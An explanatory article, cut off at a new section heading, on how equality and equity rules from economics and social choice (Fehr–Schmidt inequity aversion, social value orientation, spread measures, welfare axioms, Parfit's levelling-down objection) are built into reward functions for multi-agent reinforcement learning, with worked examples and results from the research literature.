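# Fairness and equity concepts from economics and social choice in the reward functions of AI agents

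## How a fairness rule enters an agent's reward

Research on fairness in multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several learning programs divide the benefits of what they do, among themselves or among the people they serve. It takes its rules from welfare economics, social choice theory (the study of how to combine many individuals' interests into one decision) and philosophical theories of distributive justice. Some rules aim for equality, where every agent receives the same amount. Others aim for equity, where differences in what agents receive reflect relevant differences between them, such as contribution, need or opportunity. Much of the difficulty arises when these aims conflict, because a formula that compares only amounts cannot account for why one agent received more than another.

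### Agents, rewards and returns

An agent here is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. After each step, a formula called the reward function gives the agent a number, its reward. Nobody tells the agent which actions are right. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Reuel and Ma (2024), explains that the agent tries different actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward over time. The agent's policy is how it chooses actions based on what it observes, and training changes that policy.

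An agent is trained to increase its return, which is the sum of its rewards over an episode (one run of the task), usually with later rewards discounted. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds about 0.73 to the return.

Several agents learning in the same environment form a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for how the agents' combined actions change the state, and a separate reward function for each agent. The agents' policies together make up the joint policy. Each agent's return depends on the whole joint policy. For example, the number of apples A can pick depends on whether B got to the tree first.

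Suppose a joint policy gives agent A a return of 12 and agent B a return of 2. If A learns only from its own reward, B's return does not affect A's training objective, so (12, 2) and (12, 12) score the same. A common remedy is to reward every agent with the group's total. A loss to B then lowers A's reward, but the way the total is divided still has no effect, because (12, 2), (7, 7) and (2, 12) all add up to 14.

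### Social dilemmas and three test games

Many experiments on fair agents use social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by defecting although all would be better off if all cooperated. When two players each choose to cooperate or defect, there are four possible payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the exploited cooperator gets S. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S. The condition on 2R excludes games in which the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. T > R gives players a motive of greed, since exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one, and P > S gives them a motive of fear,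 since cooperating with a defector yields less than defecting. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives. In the version Leibo and colleagues print, T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

In longer tasks, such as a game of several hundred steps, cooperation is a property of a whole policy, not of a single action. Leibo and colleagues therefore let cooperative and defecting policies play one another, take the resulting returns as R, T, S and P, and check them against the same inequalities.

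Three games of this longer kind recur throughout the research.

- **Coins.** Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, put two players on a 5 × 5 board where coins in the players' colours appear, and a player earns 1 point for any coin it moves over. If the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so every such grab lowers the total by 1.
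- **Harvest.** Agents pick apples worth 1 each, and apples regrow faster where more unpicked apples stand nearby. A patch that the agents strip bare never regrows, so quick picking pays each agent now and costs the group later.
- **Cleanup.** Apples worth 1 each grow in a field, but waste builds up in the water that feeds it, and above a certain level of waste no apples grow. Cleaning earns no reward in itself and keeps an agent away from the apples, so each agent does best when others clean.

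The descriptions of Harvest and Cleanup follow *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). All three games are still in use. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses Coins with the same scoring on a 3 × 3 board, and *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses Harvest and Cleanup.

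In Coins, rewarding the total works well. Over 100 training runs by Lerer and Peysakhovich, agents rewarded with their own points learned to take coins of every colour, while agents rewarded with the sum of both players' points took only coins of their own colour. Two selfish agents averaged 2 points each when they played together, and two trained on the sum averaged 68. But Coins is a symmetric game, and its highest total comes with an even split. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume for their method that every way of reaching the highest total divides it identically. Where that fails, they write, the agents also face the question of how to split the gains, and rewarding the sum does not determine the split.

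Cleanup is such a case, because some agents have to clean the river. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents on the group's total reward. Two learned to harvest, while the other five cleaned the river or did nothing. The Gini coefficient of apples eaten, a measure of inequality, was near 0.8. For seven agents, it ranges from 0, when all eat the same amount, to 6/7 (about 0.86), when one agent eats everything.

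The agents trained to maximise the group's total did badly at that too, so the inequality was not a trade-off for efficiency. They ate only about 40 apples an episode as a group, against roughly 120 for agents that Xu and colleagues trained on a fairer objective, the sum of the logarithms of returns. Xu and colleagues attribute the low total to the learning signal, because an agent rewarded with the group's total collects reward whatever it does and has trouble learning which of its own actions helped. Hughes and colleagues call the same obstacle the lazy agent problem. The runs were also short, at 300,000 steps in all, and Xu and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with stronger algorithms. The experiment does show that nothing in the total reward corrected a lopsided division once the agents had fallen into one.

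The split can be even more unequal with two agents. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents remove waste. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that under one baseline method, most pairs settled into a pattern where one agent removed most of the waste and the other ate almost all the apples.

### Three ways into training, and one that stays outside

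**A term in each agent's own reward.** The designer keeps each agent's own objective but subtracts a penalty when the agent's return differs from the others'. Hughes and colleagues do this with inequity aversion, which penalizes an agent for having less or more than others. Reuel and Ma describe another version based on the coefficient of variation, a measure of spread around the average. An agent with return u, in a group whose average is ū, receives a penalty of (u − ū)²/ū². If two agents have returns of 12 and 2, the average is 7 and each receives a penalty of about 0.51, even though one is much poorer.

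This approach is easy to add to an existing learning algorithm, but it has two drawbacks. First, each agent needs to know how well the others are doing, and Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fairness over Equality* that agents outside a simulation often cannot see one another's rewards. Second, the designer must choose the weight of the penalty without knowing how fair the outcomes will be. Reuel and Ma argue more generally that a programmer who embeds a fairness measure in the reward cannot precisely control how fair the outcomes are.

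The designer can replace the agents' separate objectives with **a welfare function that all agents maximise**, which combines their returns into one number. The simplest welfare function is the sum of the returns. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses a function F of every agent's return, which the designer can choose for its fairness.

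A welfare function φ combines the agents' expected returns J₁, J₂, … into a single value. By the chain rule, a small change of policy improves φ if it raises a weighted sum of the returns, where the weight on each return is the rate at which φ grows with it. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2020) derives its training rule this way. If φ is the sum of the returns, every weight is 1. If φ is the sum of their logarithms, the weight on a return J is 1/J, so one more point for an agent that has 2 counts six times as much as one more point for an agent that has 12. The weights change with the returns during training, and no separate penalty is necessary.

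The returns in a fairness rule can belong to users rather than agents. In a network of traffic lights, for example, the agents are the controllers, but the drivers are the people affected. Zimmer and colleagues therefore define fairness over users and treat fairness among agents as the special case of one user per agent.

The designer can instead keep the total return as the objective and add fairness as a constraint, allowing only policies that meet a stated standard. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the difference between two groups' returns to at most ε. A welfare function trades off the total against its distribution for every policy, but under a constraint, distribution stops mattering once a policy meets the standard.

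In practice, the constraint is often implemented as a penalty whose weight is set during training. *AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur et al., 2025) simulates a hospital team of three agents that must resuscitate a patient, and it constrains their workloads instead of their returns. Its balance index is the square of the summed workloads divided by three times the sum of their squares. The index equals 1 when all three agents do the same amount and 1/3 when one does everything. The designer picks a threshold τ, and the agents maximise the team's reward minus λ(τ − index). The multiplier λ rises when the index is below τ and falls towards 0 when it is above.

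| Method in the hospital simulation | Task success | Workload index |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 30 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Adaptive, τ = 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The last row shows a large improvement in balance with little loss of success, but the figures need careful interpretation. With τ = 0.75, the average index at the end of an episode was 0.67, below the threshold, although Ekpo and colleagues report that the constraint held 99% of the time. This may be partly because the formal constraint applies to a discounted average over the episode, not to the index at its end. With τ = 0.85, the multiplier sat at its upper limit of 20, lower than the fixed weight of 30 that had achieved only 0.47, so some feature of the method other than a heavier penalty must have produced the improvement.

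**A measure used only for evaluation** doesn't affect how the agents learn, because researchers compute it after the fact. Demir and colleagues list four such measures for social dilemmas: efficiency (total reward per step), equality, sustainability (whether rewards keep coming through the episode) and peace (how little the agents defect). In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), language models act as the agents in open-ended variants of Cleanup and Harvest, and each pursues only its own reward. The paper uses the Gini coefficient of their returns only to report results. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average return and one of the most even distributions, but no model fully resolved either dilemma.

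The same fairness formula can be used in the reward or to evaluate the results, so the two uses are easy to confuse. Xu and colleagues, for example, train on logarithms and evaluate with the Gini coefficient. They also observe that selfish agents can end up fairly equal simply because they all compete for the same apples. A good score on a fairness measure therefore does not prove that anything in the reward favoured fairness.

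### What a fair welfare function has to satisfy

An inequality index makes a poor objective by itself. The Gini coefficient is 0 at both (5, 5) and (0.5, 0.5), although everyone is better off at (5, 5). Economists therefore start from axioms, which are conditions a welfare function should meet. Zimmer and colleagues call a welfare function fair if it meets three of them.

*Impartiality* means that it doesn't matter which agent gets which return, so (12, 2) and (2, 12) are equally good. The axiom expresses the principle of treating equals equally, and Zimmer and colleagues state that they assume all users are identical. A designer who thinks A deserves more than B because A did the cleaning cannot accept the axiom in this form.

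*Efficiency*, or the Pareto condition, means that an outcome is better if at least one agent has more and none has less. So (6, 5) is better than (5, 5), even though it is less equal. Zimmer and colleagues argue that efficiency should count as part of fairness because, without it, giving everyone nothing would be as good as giving everyone 100.

Under the *Pigou–Dalton principle*, moving an amount from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, improves the outcome. For example, if A has 12 and B has 2, moving 2 from A to B gives (10, 4), which is better. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows any transfer smaller than the gap between the two, even if it reverses their order. A transfer of 9, which turns (12, 2) into (3, 11), therefore also counts as an improvement. The two versions agree given impartiality, because (3, 11)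 is then as good as (11, 3), which a transfer of 1 would produce.

Zimmer and colleagues call the Pigou–Dalton principle "equity", but by the definitions set out at the start it is a principle of equality, since it favours the transfer whatever the reason for A's larger return. The principle applies only when B receives the full amount that A gives up, which seldom happens when agents change their behaviour to help one another.

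### Four joint policies

A small example shows how much the axioms leave undecided. Two agents, A and B, can follow one of four joint policies, and both get 0 if they follow none.

| Joint policy | Return of A | Return of B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.9 | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

A loses and B gains from each row to the next, so no policy is a Pareto improvement on another. A also loses more than B gains at every step, so no step is a Pigou–Dalton transfer, which requires the loss and the gain to be equal.

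A designer who wants the largest total chooses policy 1, and one who wants the smallest gap chooses policy 4. Maximising the total violates the Pigou–Dalton axiom because it ranks (12, 2) and (10, 4) equally, while minimising the gap violates efficiency by ranking (5, 5) above (9, 8). The following sections apply the other rules, including maximin, the Nash product and range normalisation, to the same four policies.

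## Equal outcomes as a reward term

One way to reward agents for equal outcomes comes from a model of human behaviour. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt assumed that some people will give up money to reduce inequality, whether they have less or more than others. Their formula uses only the players' payoffs and two weights, so a designer can turn it into a reward function with few changes.

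### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

Suppose N players receive payoffs r₁, r₂ and so on. The utility of player i is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other players j. The weight α applies to how far player i is behind those who have more, and β to how far i is ahead of those who have less. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare the two penalties to envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people have a larger α than β, meaning that they mind falling behind more than getting ahead. The later evidence on that point is mixed, according to Hughes and colleagues.

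The Fehr–Schmidt model was meant to explain behaviour in laboratory games that looks irrational if people care only about their own money. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to divide a sum and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer, but real responders often refuse small ones. In the model, a responder who accepts a share s of the sum gets utility s − α(1 − 2s), which is negative whenever s is below α/(1 + 2α). With α = 0.5, the responder refuses anything under a quarter.

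In the dictator game, the second player has no say, and a selfish first player would keep everything. Hughes and colleagues report that most subjects give away between 10% and 50%. The model accounts for the even splits but not for the offers between nothing and half. Each unit given away lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so the model predicts that a giver will hand over half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if β is below 0.5.

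The same arithmetic applies to the four joint policies. Under policy 1, which gives A 12 and B 2, an agent B with α = 0.5 has a utility of 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3. B would rather follow no policy and have both agents get 0, just as a responder refuses a small offer. The weight on A's guilt, β, must be much larger to change A's choice. A prefers policy 2 to policy 1 only if β is above 0.56, and it chooses the equal split of policy 4 only if β is above 0.78.

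### From one payoff to a stream of rewards

Fehr and Schmidt compare payoffs from a single decision. In a Markov game, rewards arrive at different steps, so the rewards at one step are a poor guide to who is better off. Suppose two apples grow, and only one can be eaten per step. If A eats both, A is ahead by 1 at each step. If A eats the first and B eats the second, A is ahead by 1 at the first step and B is ahead by 1 at the second. The sizes of the gaps add up to 2 in both cases, although A gets everything in the first case and the division is equal in the second.

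Hughes and colleagues solved this in 2018 by giving each agent a smoothed reward e, a running total in which older rewards gradually fade:

eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a second parameter that sets how quickly past rewards lose weight. If γλ = 0.9, the gaps in smoothed reward add up to 20 over time when A eats both apples and to 2 when each agent eats one, so the penalty now differs between the two divisions.

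At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus the two Fehr–Schmidt penalties, calculated from smoothed rewards:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

Each agent has to see everyone's smoothed reward at every step to learn from this.

Smoothing also changes the effect of the weights. An agent that eats one apple more than the others incurs a penalty at every step until the apple's contribution to its smoothed reward fades. With γλ = 0.9, the gaps from that one apple add up to 10 over time, so β = 0.05 cancels half of the apple's value and β = 0.1 cancels all of it, ignoring discounting. A weight that would be negligible in a one-shot game can therefore remove any benefit from eating. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

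### Envy and guilt in Cleanup and Harvest

Each game in the 2018 experiments had five agents. Every agent saw only a 15 × 15 window of the map and could fire a beam that took 50 points from another agent and 1 point from itself. Hughes and colleagues tested the two kinds of aversion separately and compared them with selfish agents that used the same learning algorithm.

In Cleanup, guilt helped the group more than envy, which did not help. When all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's return was high. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning, which creates apples for the others to eat. An envious agent has no such reason to clean. It can fine the agents that are ahead, but fines don't make cleaning more attractive.

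In Harvest, the pattern was reversed. Guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it, while a single envious agent among the five was enough to bring a much larger improvement. That agent fined the others when they picked too fast, which taught them to leave apples to regrow. However, the group lost a large part of its gains to the fines.

Selfish agents have trouble learning that overpicking or leaving the waste leaves them fewer apples later. Inequality appears much sooner, so penalizing it gives them earlier feedback. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty in a further experiment, its benefit disappeared. This suggests that the agents cooperated because of the penalty's timing, and a different signal with the same timing might have worked as well. The success of inequity aversion in these games is therefore weak evidence that equality itself is a good objective.

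Hughes and colleagues also noted that guilty agents are easy to exploit. In Cleanup, most of the group has to share the aversion, because selfish agents can eat what the guilty ones provide.

### Later tests of inequity aversion

Later researchers have mostly used inequity aversion as a baseline for methods of their own, and it has done much worse than in 2018.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a 2022 conference paper, tested pairs of inequity-averse agents. In the standard version of Cleanup, both agents cleaned regularly in only 3 of 10 trials. In a harder version, where cleaning fails half the time, they did so in 2 of 10. The penalty made rewards in the harder version more equal than among selfish agents, but mainly because one agent left some apples for the other while still doing little of the cleaning. In Harvest, inequity-averse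 pairs earned a combined 0.43 per step, against 0.49 for selfish pairs, and divided it slightly less equally. The Harvest comparison used a single random seed, so these small differences may mean little.

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, tested groups of four agents in which some always start closer to the apples. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively, and their Gini coefficient (0.54) was about the same as selfish agents'. In Harvest, inequity aversion produced the most equal returns of the seven methods compared (a Gini coefficient of 0.087), but the returns were poor.

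The most recent test, in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), helps explain these failures. It gave the 2018 reward to agents with a newer learning algorithm and tuned the weights for each game. In Cleanup, agents with a strong guilt penalty harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs. Mohamed and colleagues suspect the cause is the smoothed reward, which includes only past rewards. An agent that has just eaten an apple therefore appears far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner too.

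In this seven-agent version of Harvest, the main problem was envy. Agents could see at every step who was ahead, and they either fined one another or almost stopped harvesting. The group's return averaged −1,935. In 2018, fines had reduced the agents' reward but protected the apples, whereas here they took away far more reward than the agents gained by harvesting.

Mohamed and colleagues changed the reward in two ways. Each agent estimates the others' rewards from its own experience of similar situations, and it adds a forecast of what each of them will earn. In Cleanup with five agents, each agent then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The poorest agent earned more than twice as much as the poorest under the 2018 reward. The group's total was about 12% below that of the most productive method in the study, which rewarded agents for the others' average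 gains and left its poorest agent with nothing.

That is the best recent result for inequity aversion, but the agents could see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues limited them to a 15 × 15 window, as in the 2018 experiments, cooperation collapsed. The forecast was then based on only a small part of the map, and agents reacted to gaps that did not exist.

### Social value orientation

A designer can also give an agent a target division of rewards and penalise it for missing the target. The idea comes from social value orientation, a concept in psychology that *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes as a person's preference for how to allocate resources between themselves and others. Some people want as much as possible for themselves, some want to beat others, and some want to maximise the total or the other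 person's share.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express a division of rewards as an angle. If an agent's reward is r and the average reward of the others is r̄, the reward angle is

θ = arctan(r̄ / r)

At 0°, the agent gets all the reward, and at 90°, the others get all of it. A target of 45° represents equality because the ratio r̄/r is then 1, so the agent gets as much as the others do on average. The agent's reward becomes r − w × |θ* − θ|, where θ* is its target angle and w is a weight. The angle θ is calculated from smoothed rewards, as in the 2018 experiments.

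Under policy 2, which gives A 10 and B 3.6, the angle is 19.8° for A and 70.2° for B. Both angles are 25.2° from equality, so A and B receive the same penalty even though B has less.

Like the Gini coefficient, the angle doesn't depend on the overall size of the rewards, so (5, 5) and (0.5, 0.5) both lie at 45°. It also uses only the average of the others' rewards, so an agent with 5 whose two companions have 10 and 0 is at 45° too, even though the three rewards are far from equal.

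McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. The table gives the group's average return.

| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° (equality) | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 564 |
| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

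Agents that aimed for equality did little better than selfish ones, and in Cleanup they earned almost nothing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because McKee and colleagues chose the weight w by testing altruistic populations and then used the same weight for all the others. In the altruistic populations, the rewards went to a small share of the agents, which made these populations less equal than most of the others.

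Another version of social value orientation uses the same angles with a different meaning. Mohamed and colleagues reward an agent with a weighted sum of its own outcome (weight cos φ) and the others' average outcome (weight sin φ). At 45° the two weights are equal, so with two agents the social term depends only on the total and is the same for (12, 2) and (7, 7). McKee's reward, by contrast, penalises (12, 2) for being unequal. A designer who reads that agents have an orientation of 45° therefore needs to check whether they aim for an equal division or for a large total.

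Demir and colleagues found that inequity aversion and social value orientation also work less well when agents earn different amounts for the same act. Their experiments fit best with the discussion of range-normalised rewards.

### Rewards built on a measure of spread

Inequity aversion compares an agent with each of the others, whereas a measure of spread describes the whole group with one number. Researchers who study fair agents mostly use three such measures, defined here for n agents with returns u₁, …, uₙ and average return ū.

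- **Coefficient of variation:** √(Σ(uᵢ − ū)² / (n − 1)) / ū. This is the standard deviation divided by the average, and it is 0 when all returns are equal.
- **Gini coefficient:** ΣΣ|uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2n Σuᵢ). It adds up the gaps between all pairs, counting each pair twice, and is also 0 under equality.
- **Jain's index:** (Σuᵢ)² / (n Σuᵢ²). This is the workload index from the hospital simulation, with n agents in place of three, and it is 1 when all returns are equal.

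The next table applies them to the four joint policies and to an added outcome in which both agents get 1.

| Outcome (A, B) | Coefficient of variation | Gini | Jain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 (12, 2) | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Policy 2 (10, 3.6) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Policy 3 (9, 3.9) | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Policy 4 (5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Added outcome (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three measures rank the outcomes in the same order, and all give (1, 1) the same score as (5, 5).

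Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the coefficient of variation. A single agent can't control the spread of the whole group, so they give each agent a reward that depends on its own distance from the average:

r̂ᵢ = (ū / c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

Here u is an agent's average reward so far, c is the largest reward an agent can get in one step, and ε is a small constant, 0.1 in the experiments. The numerator grows when the group does well, and the denominator grows when the agent moves away from the average in either direction.

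Jiang and Lu prove that if every agent learns the best policy for this reward, the agents use all the resources and each get the same amount. The proof assumes that agents can divide the resource over time in any proportion and that one agent can hardly affect the average. Under those assumptions, equality doesn't reduce the total, because agents can share the full amount evenly by taking turns.

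The four joint policies don't allow that. With c = 1 and ε = 0.1, policy 2 gives both agents a reward of 11.9, while an outcome of (2, 2) gives them 20. Both agents would therefore prefer (2, 2), although each has a lower outcome than under policy 2. The numerator reduces the reward when both agents are poor, but not by enough here to make policy 2 more rewarding.

A single policy also had difficulty learning from this reward, so Jiang and Lu built a two-level learner called FEN (Fair-Efficient Network). A controller trained on the fairness reward chooses a sub-policy every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy collects as much ordinary reward as possible, while several others behave differently and leave resources to other agents.

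In their job-scheduling task, four agents share one server that only one of them can use at a time.

| Method | Server in use | Coefficient of variation | Poorest agent's share of time | Richest agent's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| FEN's reward, single policy | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

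The single policy reached a fairly equal division partly by leaving the server idle much of the time. The two-level learner reached a more equal division and kept the server busy. Both used the same reward, so the improvement in efficiency came from how the agents learned.

The inequity-averse baseline may also have been at a disadvantage because Jiang and Lu's formula for it compares ordinary rewards without smoothing. If they trained the agents on the formula as printed, the total penalty was the same whether agents took turns or one agent kept the server, since exactly one agent earns a reward at each step when the server is in use.

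Two other tasks show when fairness can raise the total. In one, ten agents chase targets, and each catch makes an agent larger and faster, so early winners keep winning. Selfish agents caught 791 targets in total, ranging from 1 to 202 per agent. FEN agents caught 830, ranging from 79 to 94 per agent. In the other task, five agents make different parts of one product, and the scarcest part limits the number of finished products. FEN agents made 48 products and selfish agents made 19. Surplus parts are wasted in this task, so the result is weak evidence about tasks in which equality lowers the total.

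### Who is treated unequally

A single measure of spread does not show which agents are badly off or how many. For example, two groups of four agents with returns of (3, 3, 1, 1) and (3.41, 2, 2, 0.59) have the same average, coefficient of variation and Jain's index. Yet nobody in the first group receives the average return, while two agents in the second receive exactly that, one receives much more and one much less.

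*Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that responds to this difference. The paper calls its aim equity but defines it as nearly equal outcomes for agents with equal entitlements, so it is a standard of equality.

Their method starts with a tolerance band around the average. If x̄ is the average outcome and τ is the tolerance, an agent's excess is

eᵢ = max(|xᵢ − x̄| − τx̄, 0)

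If the average is 10 and τ = 0.2, any outcome between 8 and 12 has an excess of 0, and outcomes of 5 and 15 both have an excess of 3. The list of excesses shows which agents are outside the band and by how much.

Nguyen and colleagues then calculate the smallest amount of excess that would have to move between agents for everyone to have the same excess. If E is the total excess and N the number of agents, this amount is

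H = ½ Σ|eᵢ − E/N|

During training, the agents maximise the team's return while keeping the expected value of H/N below a limit. The penalty's multiplier λ adjusts as they train, as in the hospital simulation. Each agent outside the band also gets its own penalty, proportional to its excess.

The measure has a serious flaw because it checks whether agents are equally far from the average rather than whether their outcomes are equal. Two agents are always equally far from their average, so H is 0 for any division between them, including (12, 2).

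The problem also occurs in larger groups. Suppose four agents have outcomes (4, 4, 0, 0) and the tolerance is 0. Everyone is 2 away from the average, so H = 0. If the second agent gives 2 to the third, the outcomes become (4, 2, 2, 0) and H rises to 2, which indicates a worse division, even though the transfer made the division more equal by the Pigou–Dalton principle. This example contradicts Nguyen and colleagues' proposition that such transfers never increase H.

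An individual agent also loses as much reward for being below the average as for being the same distance above it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the direction often matters and suggest splitting the measure into two parts.

The constraint was tested on the job-scheduling task by adding it to several existing learning methods, with 100 runs each. COMA and WQMIX are general methods for training cooperating agents. Each table cell shows the result without the constraint and then with it.

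| Learning method | Server in use | Poorest agent's share of time | Coefficient of variation | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.00 → 0.03 | 1.43 → 0.99 | 17.58 → 10.46 |
| FEN | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 1.04 → 0.81 | 10.90 → 7.43 |
| WQMIX | 0.35 → 0.78 | 0.06 → 0.03 | 0.22 → 0.98 | 0.05 → 9.08 |

With COMA and FEN, the constraint reduced inequality with little or no loss of server use. The divisions were still very unequal. An equal split of a fully used server would give each agent 0.25 of the time, but the poorest agent never got more than 0.05 with the constraint. With WQMIX, server use more than doubled, but H rose from almost 0 to 9.08 and the poorest agent's share halved. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a move to a more productive way of working, but it's hard to see it as a success for a constraint meant to limit inequality.

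Jiang and Lu reported in 2019 that FEN had a coefficient of variation of 0.17 in job scheduling, but Nguyen and colleagues measured 1.04. Differences in training or tuning may explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a method's fairness score in one research group's experiments may not carry over to another's.

### The levelling-down objection

All these rewards can favour an outcome in which everyone has less. With α = 0.5, agent B's Fehr–Schmidt utility under policy 2 is 3.6 − 0.5 × 6.4 = 0.4. If both agents got 1, B's utility would be 1. B therefore prefers (1, 1) to (10, 3.6), although B would get 2.6 less and A would get 9 less. B prefers any equal split that gives each agent more than 0.4.

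The philosopher Derek Parfit named this problem the levelling-down objection in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that made the better-off as poor as everyone else would be an improvement in one respect, even though it helped nobody. In Parfit's example, someone who holds this view seems to have to say that it would be better in one way if sighted people lost their sight, which seems absurd to many people.

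Trained agents do level down when they can. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the remaining apples from the richer agent's room, but it gained no apples by doing so. Envious agents pressed the button, while selfish agents never did.

The most common egalitarian reply to Parfit is that equality is one value among others. A pluralist can say that (1, 1) is better than (10, 3.6) in one respect and much worse overall. A designer can apply this view by scoring each joint policy as the total minus k times the gap. With two agents, the score is (1 − k) times the larger return plus (1 + k) times the smaller. As long as k is below 1, raising either return raises the score, so an outcome that is worse for both agents always scores lower. With k = 0.5, policy 2 scores 10.4, the highest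 of the four, and (1, 1) scores 2.

This solution works for a score that all agents share, but not for B's own Fehr–Schmidt utility. When B's return is lower than A's, B's utility is (1 + α) times its own return minus α times A's return. A's gains therefore lower B's utility for any α above 0, so a smaller α makes levelling down rarer but doesn't rule it out.

The guilt term, by contrast, never favours a loss for both agents as long as β is at most 1, because when A is ahead, its utility is (1 − β) times its own return plus β times B's. With smoothed rewards, the limit on β is much lower because the penalty repeats. If γλ = 0.9, the limit is about 0.1, again ignoring discounting. Above that limit, an agent that is ahead raises its utility by giving up apples that nobody else will get. This fits what Mohamed and colleagues saw in Cleanup, where agents with a strong guilt penalty stopped eating.

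A designer could therefore keep guilt and drop envy, but envy is what made agents punish overpicking in Harvest. A willingness to level down can also be useful as a threat. For example, a responder who refuses small offers in the ultimatum game may receive better ones. Parfit objects to the view that equality is good in itself, so his objection doesn't rule out this defence, which treats equality only as a means of getting others to behave better. The defence depends on the threat working. The fines led to sustainable picking in the 2018 version of Harvest but left the group with a large loss in the seven-agent version.

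The philosopher Larry Temkin challenges the assumption behind the objection, which is that an outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He points to desert, since many people think it would be bad if the wicked ended up better off than saints, even if nobody was worse off as a result. If that judgement makes sense, fairness can matter for reasons other than benefits to particular people. Temkin's argument supports the claim that (1, 1) is better in one respect, but it doesn't give a designer any reason to build agents that would choose it.

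Some egalitarians instead hold that equality counts only when it benefits at least one person. A designer could apply this by first excluding every outcome that is worse for everyone than some available alternative and then choosing the most equal of the rest. In the example, this removes (1, 1) and selects policy 4. The rule is harder to use in training, because the agents discover which outcomes are available only as they learn. An agent that has never experienced policy 2 cannot determine that (1, 1) is inferior to it.

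Parfit's alternative was to give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, without comparing them with anyone else, and several welfare functions work this way. He also described a kind of egalitarianism that escapes the objection. On this view, inequality is objectionable only when it results from wrongdoing or unfair treatment, so nothing is gained when a disaster makes everyone equally poor. A reward based on this view would have to depend on how A came to have 10 while B had 3.6, information that the two returns alone don't contain.

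## When an unequal outcome is equitable

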